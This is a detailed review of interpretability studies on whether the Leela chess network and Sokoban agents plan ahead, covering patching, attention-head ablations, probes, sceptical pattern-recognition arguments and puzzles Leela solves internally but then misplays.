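Q(a) is the average evaluation of the boards the search has reached through that move, and P(a) is the probability the network gave it. N(a) counts the visits to the move so far, N counts the visits to all moves from that board, and c is a factor that grows slowly. The search therefore favours moves that have led to good positions, as well as moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. At the end, each move's share of the visits from the current board becomes its target probability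 π(a), and training lowers the loss

−Σ π(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the network's own probability. If 90% of the visits went to the knight move, for example, training would push the network's probability for it towards 0.9. The network that Jenner and colleagues used learned in this way from searches by an earlier Leela model.

The target thus depends on positions several moves ahead, but the network has to reproduce it without searching. It could work out future moves internally, or it could learn which features of a board usually go with the moves that search ranks highly. The loss depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish between these methods.

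### Puzzles that a weaker network gets wrong

Even strong human players choose many moves without calculating ahead, and Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. To find suitable ones, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that came from human games. Each has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides, which is at least three moves long. They then compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

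- The weak network gives each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10%. This removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50% when it sees the board at that point.
- The weak network gives the opponent's first reply at least 50%. The reply is then fairly obvious, so there is one particular 3rd move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained after filtering. Jenner and colleagues report that their early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and the effects often small. The results became cleaner once they removed the puzzles that the weak network could solve.

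### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching requires a partner for each puzzle, as "Miss Muffet sat on" was for "Humpty Dumpty sat on". When Jenner and colleagues used random puzzles as partners, many parts of the network seemed important, so they learned little. They needed a nearly identical board on which the winning move no longer worked, for a reason that was hard to detect.

For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. They then chose one as follows:

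1. Keep the boards on which Leela's probability for the original winning move falls below 10%.
2. Discard those on which the weak network's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2.
3. Discard those that Leela evaluates as clearly better for the player. On such boards the original move may look worse only because the change has created an even better one, such as capturing an exposed queen.
4. From the rest, take the board that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

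In the knight puzzle, the altered board differs at h6. A piece on that square blocks the rook's line from h4 to the king, so there is no checkmate. The knight can still attack the king from g6 and the pawn can still capture the knight, so the sacrifice looks much the same until the rook is due to move.

A change to the position can make a move fail for an obvious reason. For example, if the change puts an enemy pawn where it attacks the target square, a simple rule about attacked squares is enough to reject the move, and patching would mainly locate that rule. The experiment therefore uses only changes that the weak network barely responds to, which focuses it on what Leela computes and the weak network doesn't. That isn't necessarily look-ahead, since Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and may also have learned better heuristics.

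Jenner and colleagues then ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced the hidden state of one square at one layer with the corresponding state from the altered board. They repeated this for every square and layer, and measured how far each replacement lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives that move.

In the knight puzzle, the most important square is h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The averages over all puzzles show the same order: the altered square, then the 3rd move's target, then the 1st move's target. After layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average.

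For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves, then took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. These largest effects averaged only 0.55. The comparison is demanding because the strongest square is chosen separately for each puzzle, while the 3rd move's target is fixed in advance.

A drop of d in the log odds multiplies the odds by e⁻ᵈ, so its effect on the probability depends on the starting point:

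| Probability before patching | After a drop of 0.55 (strongest other square) | After a drop of 1.88 (3rd move's target) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 70.7% | 58% | 27% |
| 90% | 84% | 58% |

The middle row starts from the probability that Leela assigns to the knight move, according to Sandmann and colleagues. The drops are averages over all puzzles, so the row doesn't show what happened in this puzzle.

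The set-up makes h6 and g6 important, because the two boards differ only at h6 and Leela computes the score of the knight move partly from g6. Nothing in the architecture makes h4 special. Any network that responds correctly to both boards has to get information about h6 to f4 or g6, but attention could carry it there directly. In Leela, much of it seems to pass through h4, where the rook would land, as one would expect if the network represents the rook's move there.

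The effects also vary a lot around these averages. In *38.3*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Erik Jenner told Filan (2024) that the effects are often large where they occur, but that some of the filtered puzzles show almost none. Jenner thought many of these exceptions had reasonable explanations, but acknowledged them as one of the main grounds for scepticism.

### Heads that connect the two moves

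If Leela uses information at h4 to choose the knight move, attention has to carry it to another square. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads separately. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one with which the 1st move's target attends to the 3rd move's target. In the knight puzzle, this weight determines how much of h4's value vector enters the head's output at g6. Setting it to zero removes what this head carries from h4 to g6 and leaves its other weights unchanged.

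This weight is one of about 1.5 million attention weights the network has for each board, yet in more than 10% of the puzzles, zeroing it lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

But the drop was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles, so L12H12 can't be the whole mechanism. Other heads may carry the same information and make up for its loss. Sandmann and colleagues also tested other look-ahead heads that Cruz (2025) identified in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

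The timing fits this account. To find the top-ranked move at each layer, Sandmann and colleagues switched off all later layers and converted the hidden states into move probabilities. In the knight puzzle, a rook move to c4, which attacks Black's queen, ranked first from layer 4 to layer 8. The knight move stayed below 10% through layer 7 and ranked first at layer 9 with 15%. Its probability then rose from 35% after layer 11 to 53% after layer 12, which contains L12H12, and ended at 70.7%. Layer 12 has other components too, so this one example doesn't show that the head caused the rise.

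L12H12 seems to carry information from the later move to the earlier one. Jenner and colleagues also found piece-movement heads, which may compute the consequences of the later move. Attention in each of these heads follows the moves of one type of piece, so in a rook head, each square attends mostly to squares in its own row and column. By inspecting attention patterns, they identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks.

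The researchers left out kings, pawns and queens. The puzzles contain few king moves to test, and pawns move differently when they capture. There seemed to be only a few queen heads, perhaps because rook and bishop heads together cover the queen's moves.

To test whether these heads help evaluate the 3rd move, Jenner and colleagues again block information from its target square. For the rook move to h4, they set every attention weight on h4 to zero in all the rook heads, except the weight from the source square d4, so the network can still consider the rook's move itself. The ablation is meant to block only information about the move's consequences, such as the rook's attack on the king.

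In 60% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5. Doing the same in heads for other piece types, or cutting off a random square, had little effect. For this test, Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles with more than three moves, so that there was something left to analyse after the third. The knight puzzle illustrates the procedure but isn't part of the result.

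The dependence on piece type is good evidence that Leela treats the square as a place for a particular piece. If h4 were important for some general reason, cutting it off in the bishop and knight heads should have done more damage. But rook heads probably also handle the moves rooks can make and the squares they attack in the current position, so the ablation may remove information about the present board as well as the consequences of a future move.

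More recent work confirms that Leela networks have attention components for particular pieces. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the attention and feed-forward parts of BT4, a newer Leela network, into separate features and compared many of them with the rules of chess. All the sampled activations of one attention feature were on squares that the player's own knight could reach, and the feature covered 61% of such squares. For a feature that follows the player's bishops, the figures were 99% and 86%. These features start from where the pieces now stand, so they don't show that the network uses the same mechanism for where pieces would stand after later moves.

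Leela has a second output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from the same 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching and ablation experiments using the probability of winning instead of the probability of the best move, and got similar results. Ablating L12H12, for example, lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49. These results suggest that information about the 3rd move also affects the network's evaluation of the position, but they are not independent confirmation, because the two outputs share almost all their computation.

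### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

The interventions show that hidden states at h4 affect the choice of the knight move, but not what those states encode. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to identify the 3rd move, and they based its design on L12H12. Leaving aside a scaling factor and an extra term specific to Leela, that head computes how strongly g6 attends to h4 from the score (W_Q h_g6) · (W_K h_h4), where h_g6 and h_h4 are the hidden states on the two squares. The probe has the same form but learns its own matrices, U and V:

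Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c )

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and y runs over all 64 squares. U and V each reduce a hidden state from 768 numbers to 32. The learned constant c is the same for every square, so it cancels out in the softmax. The probe is bilinear because the score is linear in each hidden state when the other is fixed.

For the knight puzzle, the probe takes the state at g6, compares it with the state at every square, and is right if h4 gets the highest score. A second probe of the same kind then looks for the square where the 3rd move starts, s₃:

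Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax_y( (U′ h_y) · (V′ h_t₃) + c′ )

Given the target square h4, this probe should output d4. Jenner and colleagues trained it on the true target square, t₃, but tested it on the first probe's prediction, so it can't correct an error in that prediction.

They fitted a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose with depth, peaking at 92% for the target square after layer 12. Probes on the randomly initialised copy reached 15%, well above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 squares, so some of the information is available without any trained layers.

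Sandmann and colleagues repeated the test on 23,601 solved puzzles and got 90% accuracy. They used the original network, which also takes in the seven preceding boards. Jenner and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs to work without this history, because altered boards don't have one. The similar accuracy suggests that the fine-tuning didn't cause the earlier result.

The probe receives the 1st move's target square from Leela's own output. Finding h4 is much easier with the knight's move to g6 already given than finding the whole line from the board. But the probe on the random network receives the same input, so this can't explain the gap between 15% and 92%.

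The probe could still be working out the move rather than reading it from the network, because the trained network's features are more useful than those of the random baseline. Jenner and colleagues could have checked this by training the same probe on the hidden states of the weak network, which has also learned to play chess but can't solve these puzzles. If that probe also found h4, the 92% accuracy would be weak evidence of look-ahead.

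Jenner told Filan that the probe result would be hard to interpret on its own, and that the interventions don't use the directions the probe found. Subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden states often made Leela play worse, but other changes to the states did similar damage. The researchers also had no result in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela choose a different move, which would have linked the information the probe reads to the network's choice of move. Without such a result, the case for look-ahead depends on the separate experiments pointing to the same squares.

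### What the design leaves open

All these experiments use puzzles that Leela solves, because when Leela fails, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, and researchers wouldn't know which one to look for. But this selection also makes the 3rd move easier to predict. It guarantees that Leela gives the rook move a probability of at least 50% once the first two moves are on the board, and without a guarantee like this, a probe probably couldn't reach 92% accuracy. Because the experiments leave out the puzzles Leela fails, they also can't show how often it represents a winning line but plays something else, which Sandmann and colleagues investigated separately.

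The puzzles are also unusual positions. Jenner and colleagues say the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, although they didn't measure this systematically. Much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, so look-ahead may explain only part of its play. In the interview, Jenner guessed that Leela always looks ahead to some extent, but that heuristics are often sufficient to choose a move.

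Sacrifices are over-represented in the filtered puzzles. In 83% of these puzzles, the 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square, compared with 47% before filtering. This usually means the player gives up a piece and the opponent captures it, as on g6. The weak network probably has particular trouble with sacrifices, so removing the puzzles it can solve raises the proportion of sacrifices.

The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17% of puzzles, although most followed the same pattern. The exception was the head L12H12, where zeroing the single weight between the two target squares had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. This head may do something different in these puzzles, so the evidence that it carries information from a later move to an earlier one comes mainly from sacrifices.

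It is also puzzling that the 2nd move has no comparable effect. Someone calculating the line would have to consider the pawn's capture before the rook's checkmate. When the 1st and 2nd moves share a target, patching can't separate their roles, but the 2nd move's target didn't stand out in the other puzzles either. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter much, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's move look worse. The latter explanation makes sense if Leela evaluates moves roughly as a chess program does:

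value of White's move = lowest value for White among the positions after each of Black's replies

Removing Black's best reply from this list can't lower the minimum, so it shouldn't make the network switch away from the knight move. But the patching result would be the same if Leela connected the knight move directly with the rook move and never represented the reply.

Finally, every experiment follows only the principal variation. Jenner and colleagues use the word "search" for comparing several lines, which they don't claim to have shown. Leela might examine one promising line and, if it fails, fall back on a move that heuristics rate as safe. The order of the computation is also unknown. Leela might start from the checkmate on h4 and work back to a move that prepares it, or it might evaluate possible first moves by their best continuations.

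Jenner told Filan about an informal test of whether Leela compares lines. The researchers set up a few positions in which either of two first moves leads to checkmate. Leela still evaluated the position as winning when they intervened on one of these moves, but intervening on both lowered the evaluation by more than the two separate effects combined. This would be expected if Leela needs only one of the lines to work. The researchers couldn't find enough suitable puzzles for a systematic experiment and left the test out of the paper. Cruz later reported evidence that the same network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

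## Could pattern recognition explain the chess results?

Strong players often find a move like the knight sacrifice on g6 without calculating. They recognise a king stuck in the corner, a knight that can give check beside it and a rook that can move to the h column. Leela may have learned many such patterns. The square h4 could then affect Leela's choice of move because the pattern includes a condition about h4, even if the network never represents one move following another.

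A pseudonymous forum user, p.b., raised this objection in 2024 in reply to the post introducing Jenner and colleagues' results. According to p.b., the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h column. It then learns when this sacrifice fails, for example when a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. With enough examples, the pattern accounts for everything that decides whether the sacrifice works, including whether the rook can use h4.

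Pattern recognition can explain the main results. Patching h4 disrupts a condition the pattern depends on, and the head L12H12 carries information about that condition to g6, where the network scores the knight move. The rook heads convey that a rook on h4 would attack along the column. A probe can predict h4 from the hidden state at g6 because the pattern links the two squares.

However, a list of mating squares on the current board would not be enough. At the start, White's own knight blocks the rook's path to h4 and Black's pawn shields the king along the h column, so h4 isn't yet a mating square. The pattern has to include squares that become mating squares only after the pieces in the way move.

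Leela networks do have features that detect threats even when pieces are in the way. In BT4, the newer Leela network, Lin and colleagues found one that activates on squares where an opposing rook or queen threatens a check within two moves, with up to two pieces blocking the path. About 98% of its sampled activations fitted this rule. A similar feature for the player's own rook could mark h4 without representing the moves that clear the path. Lin and colleagues also traced the knight puzzle through BT4. A group of features for rook attacks was active on h4, and attention features in later layers carried this information to g6. Lin and colleagues regard this as confirmation of look-ahead, but a learned pattern that includes a condition on h4 could produce the same activity.

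### Where the two explanations differ

p.b. distinguishes looking ahead from pattern recognition by how well the network copes with combinations it has never seen. Suppose that no training game included a bishop blocking this mate. The bishop's diagonal from d2 to h6 opens only when the knight leaves f4. A network that looks ahead could apply its general knowledge of bishop moves to the later position and find the block, but p.b. argues that one relying on patterns would still play the sacrifice, even though it knows how bishops move.

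Jenner replied that there is a continuous spectrum between the two. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares only, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It could extend the pattern to any piece that captures on g6, then to any mate by a rook, and so on towards a general algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle because its attention heads seem to do the same job in many positions. p.b. answered that the objection holds without a sharp boundary, because a network that clearly relies on patterns could still produce the same experimental results.

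p.b. is right about the patching results, which show that information on h4 matters but not how the network computed it. The heads are harder to explain if Leela stores each tactic separately, because L12H12 links the squares of the 1st and 3rd moves across puzzles with different pieces and squares. But patterns can share components too, so the heads count against simple memorisation more than against pattern recognition in general.

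p.b. also proposed an experiment. Train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, but remove one type of mate from the examples for the second task. A network that looks ahead could follow the moves it already knows how to find and recognise the mate at the end. One that relies on patterns would have never seen this pattern labelled as mate. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the type of mate was narrow and the two outputs shared most of their computation. Success would then be weak evidence of look-ahead, though failure would still support p.b.

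*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024) used a simpler test, based on Leela's own estimate of its chance of winning. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of 1,895 problems by chess composers, each with only one winning move. If it had calculated as far as the forced mate in the mating problems it solved, its estimate should have been close to 100%. The estimate averaged only about 40% in those problems, regardless of the mate's length, compared with about 30% in the mating problems it failed. Leela also solved long mates more often than short ones, although longer mates are harder to calculate.

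Jenner argued that these problems are too hard for Leela, which often gets the first move right because the move looks natural, not because Leela has calculated why it works. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by removing puzzles that the weak network could solve. p.b. conceded that a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead would also fit the results.

The result about length may also be specific to composed problems, where the short mates tend to have the most surprising first moves. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, BT4's accuracy fell from 99.6% for mate in one to 89.0% for mate in three and 70.7% for mate in five, counting only the winning side's moves. We would expect this drop if BT4 looks ahead, but pattern recognition could also explain it, because any particular long combination is rarer in the training data than a short one.

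A more direct way to test generalisation is to control what a network sees in training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a different chess transformer, with 270 million parameters, to predict the best move without search. They removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece, such as one with three white queens. The network then had to solve puzzles with these unfamiliar sets of pieces:

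| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with a strong chess program's best move | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | not tested |

The small drop on puzzles shows that the network's tactical skill doesn't depend on having seen the same set of pieces before. But Mészáros and colleagues removed certain sets of pieces from the training data, not a type of tactic, so the network could have applied familiar patterns to the new boards. It also received the new board after every move, so it could solve a whole puzzle without representing the later moves in advance. Its near-total failure on the boards with many knights shows that its ability to choose good moves is limited, even where it still mostly follows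 the rules.

### Longer lines, sorted by square

Cruz repeated the patching, probing and ablation experiments on Leela with lines of up to seven moves. Jenner and colleagues had noticed that their results were weaker when the first two moves went to different squares. To separate such cases, Cruz labeled each puzzle by the squares where its moves land. The first target square gets the number 1, and each new square gets the next number.

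The knight puzzle is labelled 112 because its moves land on g6, g6 and h4. If all three moves land on different squares, the label is 123. A five-move puzzle labelled 11223 typically has two sacrifices. The opponent captures on the first square, the player gives up another piece on a second square, and the final move goes to a third.

Patching the target of the 5th move affected Leela's choice of its 1st move in most types of five-move puzzle. The size of the effect depended on how the last three moves were related, and the same order appeared in three-move puzzles:

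| Last three moves | What typically happens | Three-move label | Five-move example | Effect of patching the last target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two on the same square | the opponent captures a piece, then the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | strong |
| All on different squares | the opponent replies elsewhere | 123 | 11234 | moderate |
| Last two on the same square | the player captures the piece that has just moved | 122 | 11233 | weak |

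For the 7th move, Cruz used about 2,200 additional puzzles. Patching had small effects. In one type of puzzle where all the later moves go to new squares, a probe for the 7th move's target did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is close to Leela's limit.

L12H12 also worked over these longer distances. In puzzles labelled 11223, it carried information directly from the 5th target to the 1st, and in three types of seven-move puzzle it carried some weakly from the 7th to the 1st. A general look-ahead mechanism would plausibly reuse its parts like this, and learning every long combination as a separate pattern would be inefficient for Leela.

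But the reuse also fits the sceptical account. L12H12 may connect a sacrifice with the square of the decisive attack whenever this arrangement appears, without representing how many moves lie between them. Cruz describes the head's behaviour as general pattern matching that doesn't depend on timing. The rule also has exceptions. In puzzles labelled 12334, the head mainly carried information from the 3rd target to the 1st, although the rule predicts that the 5th should matter more.

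The dependence on squares fits poorly with look-ahead. When the player's next move captures a piece that has just moved, someone calculating the line has to consider that capture as carefully as any other move, yet patching its square had little effect. A sceptic can easily explain this, because the square matters only after the opponent moves there and so may have no special role on the present board. But patching this square disturbs both the opponent's move and the player's capture, and the two effects may partly cancel out, which would also explain the result.

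L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active when it didn't. In three-move puzzles labelled 122 or 123, no single head had a strong effect. These results point more to a collection of specialised mechanisms than to a single procedure for exploring moves. However, an efficient look-ahead mechanism might treat checkmate separately because it ends the game and needs no further evaluation. A mechanism spread over many heads would also not show up when Cruz patched them one at a time.

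Probes could read the opponent's moves from Leela's hidden states, so the states contain some information about those moves. It isn't clear that the network uses this information, because the opponent's moves had no clear direct role in any type of puzzle where they went to squares not shared with other moves.

### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line per puzzle. Cruz searched more than four million Lichess puzzles for positions in which Leela gave substantial probability to two lines, and found 609. Leela had to give each line's first move a probability of at least 30%, and each later move at least 70% once the preceding moves had been played. To avoid ambiguous results, Cruz excluded puzzles whose best line ended in mate, and also required the two lines to have different target squares for their first moves and for their third moves.

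Patching the third target of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela considers both lines and weighs their later consequences.

The rise itself adds little evidence, because the probabilities have to sum to one. Suppose Leela gives each of two moves 50%, and a patch lowers the log odds of one by 0.5. That move falls to about 38%, so the other rises to about 62% even if the patch had no separate effect on it. The finding that squares from both lines matter in the same position is more informative, because it rules out Leela representing only its favourite line in these puzzles. However, two patterns that each support a different first move could also produce this result. The published results are also based on small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles for each arrangement of squares.

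Cruz also wanted to study sacrifices in which Leela's two preferred moves both led to mate in two. None of the Lichess puzzles qualified, so Cruz made some by hand. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions, although L12H12 still attended weakly to the relevant squares. Failure on an unusual combination is what p.b. would expect. But Leela may have found the mates and played something else, since Sandmann and colleagues showed that its late layers can override a solution.

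Cruz concludes that the experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. The simplest sceptical account is that Leela memorised each tactic separately. The experiments make this less likely, because separate memories would not explain the shared heads or the effects five moves ahead. But Leela could still be combining many general-purpose patterns, some of which include squares that become important later.

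### Sokoban, where researchers can edit the plan

Researchers have stronger evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that keeps its hidden states from one step to the next and runs through its three layers three times before each action. The network learned from rewards alone, with no built-in search or model of how actions change the board.

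Its hidden states form a grid that matches the maze, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board. Probes that read a single square's hidden state did almost as well as those that read the surrounding three-by-three patch, so the network seems to store each part of the route on the square where it applies. The predictions usually joined into paths from boxes to targets.

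Bush and colleagues then edited these paths. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. To change its mind, they used the probe's own vectors. They added the vector for "never" to the hidden states along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar length:

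| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked, so disturbing the short route can be enough to send the agent the other way. But their success varied widely, and the trained vectors were much more reliable. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the edit also changed the predictions on squares they hadn't touched, as if the network had formed a new plan around the change.

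Extra time before acting improved the agent's plans. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers. The probes predicted its future behaviour more accurately over those passes. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plans well. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, cite an earlier finding that showing the same type of network the first board ten times before it acted raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%.

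Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of how such a network makes its plans. In a separately trained copy, they found that individual channels, each holding one number per square, represent movement in a particular direction. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route in four steps:

1. It activates the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
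2. Small sets of weights extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. If two routes require different moves from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Several experiments support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the stored values from the 59 channels that represent routes, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Removing only 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by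 1.4.

p.b. found this kind of generality missing in the evidence from chess. The weights that extend a route apply the same rule on every square, so the network can assemble a new path. But the larger board required a change to the weights, which suggests that the unmodified network has trouble maintaining very long routes.

### What has no counterpart in chess

The most important difference between the Sokoban and chess results is that researchers wrote a different future route into the Sokoban agent's hidden states and the agent followed it. Jenner and colleagues report no such result for Leela. They used their probe only to predict the 3rd move, and their patches, like Cruz's, disturb the information on a square without writing in a chosen future move.

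The test with extra thinking time can't be run on Leela because the network has no loop to repeat. Its 15 layers have different weights and run once for each board. Another commenter on the forum post suggested that this design may make deep look-ahead harder to learn. But repetition isn't essential for planning, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence.

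Researchers have also not identified a chess equivalent of the route-building rule that Taufeeque and colleagues found in the weights of a Sokoban network. Lin and colleagues come closest, but they trace how features interact in individual positions, while the Sokoban rule describes what the network does on any board.

Such a rule is easier to find in Sokoban than in chess. Sokoban has no opponent, and a plan is a path through neighbouring squares, which suits a network that passes information between neighbours. In chess, a plan has to allow for replies, and one move can change what pieces across the board can do. The Sokoban results show that training without built-in search can produce planning, but they therefore don't show whether it did so in Leela.

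## Does the move Leela works out ahead decide the move it plays?

The link between the line Leela represents and the move it plays is less certain than in the Sokoban agent. Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so the line they looked for always began with the move Leela chose. Sandmann and colleagues looked for puzzles where Leela's move differs from the first move of the winning line. They found thousands in which the winning move ranks first partway through the network, but Leela plays something else.

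### The move after each layer

Sandmann and colleagues found these puzzles with the same method that produced the layer-by-layer rankings for the knight puzzle. The output head scores the moves with all later layers switched off, a technique known as the logit lens in work on language models. Leela rescales its hidden states twice in every layer, so a state from the middle of the network isn't on the scale the output head normally receives. The version adapted for Leela therefore sets the attention and feed-forward outputs of the later layers to zero but keeps their rescaling.

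Barez and colleagues warn that applying the output head to intermediate states may give misleading results, because these states can have a different format from final ones. They also point out that the method is correlational. The move ranked first after layer 8 is the one the network would play if it stopped there, but the full network may never have selected that move. A trained decoder might translate the states better, but researchers usually train such decoders to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide differences between the intermediate states and that output.

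Two checks suggest that the readings are meaningful. Changing how the method treats some constant terms altered the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The shortened networks also play better chess as they get deeper. Their tournament rating rose from 351 with no layers to 1,030 after layer 8 and 1,670 after layer 13, the second to last of Leela's 15 layers, which are numbered from 0. The full network was rated 2,268, so the last layer adds about 600 points, although it also discards some correct solutions.

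### Puzzles that Leela forgets

A forgotten puzzle is one where the correct first move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. Every other move loses, according to the chess program Stockfish, but Leela prefers to retreat the queen to c8:

| Move | After layer 0 | After layer 11 | After layer 12 | After layer 13 | Final output |
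|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen captures on f1 | 46% | 60% | 88% | 31% | 6% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37% |

The capture already ranks first after a single layer, which is very unlikely to have worked out a forced mate. A general preference for captures is a more plausible explanation. The rise from 60% to 88% fits look-ahead better, because it happens in layer 12, which contains the head L12H12. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so an early layer that favours aggressive moves will sometimes rank the right move first without working out what follows. Meeting the definition of a forgotten puzzle therefore doesn't on its own show that Leela solved the puzzle internally.

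To find puzzles where look-ahead is more likely, Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles much as the original study did, but also excluded mates in one. For the forgotten puzzles, they required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with 23,601 solved ones.

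### Look-ahead in puzzles that Leela fails

In a forgotten puzzle, researchers have a reason to look for the winning line even though Leela fails, because the line's first move ranked first at some layer. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three original tests on these puzzles:

- Patching the target square of the 3rd move had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers, and the effect declined after layer 11, as in solved puzzles. The effects were somewhat smaller, since the correct move has less probability to lose.
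- Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 that connects the targets of the 3rd and 1st moves lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6%, it had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.
- Probes identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

Probes on a randomly initialised network also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so the lower accuracy may partly mean that these lines are harder to predict. The researchers had to give the probe the correct first move, because Leela doesn't play it in these puzzles. Someone who didn't know the solution would probably supply Leela's own move instead, which starts a different line.

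By one measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching. In these, patching the 3rd move's target lowered the log odds by more than 95% of patches on random squares did. This still leaves open whether look-ahead put the correct move in first place. To test that, Sandmann and colleagues took the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. They then zeroed individual attention weights and checked how often the move lost first place:

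| Weights set to zero | Correct move loses first place |
|---|---|
| L12H12, from the 3rd move's target to the 1st | 29.9% |
| L12H12, all 4,095 others | 9.8% |
| The weight between the two targets in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

The second head, L13H3, partly makes up for the loss of the first. Since other parts of the network may carry the same information, the researchers treat these percentages as lower bounds on how often the intermediate solution needs look-ahead. But even after they cut both connections, the network still ranked the correct move first in more than half of the puzzles, and some of those solutions may not depend on look-ahead.

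These results answer part of the objection that the original evidence came only from successes. The same signs of look-ahead appear when Leela plays the wrong move, so they aren't a by-product of selecting puzzles where it plays the right one. However, the new dataset includes only puzzles whose winning move ranked first at some layer and, as in the original study, whose continuation Leela can play correctly. The tests therefore don't cover puzzles that Leela fails at every layer. They also don't show whether Leela looks ahead or recognises a pattern, because late layers could override either a recognised pattern or a calculated line.

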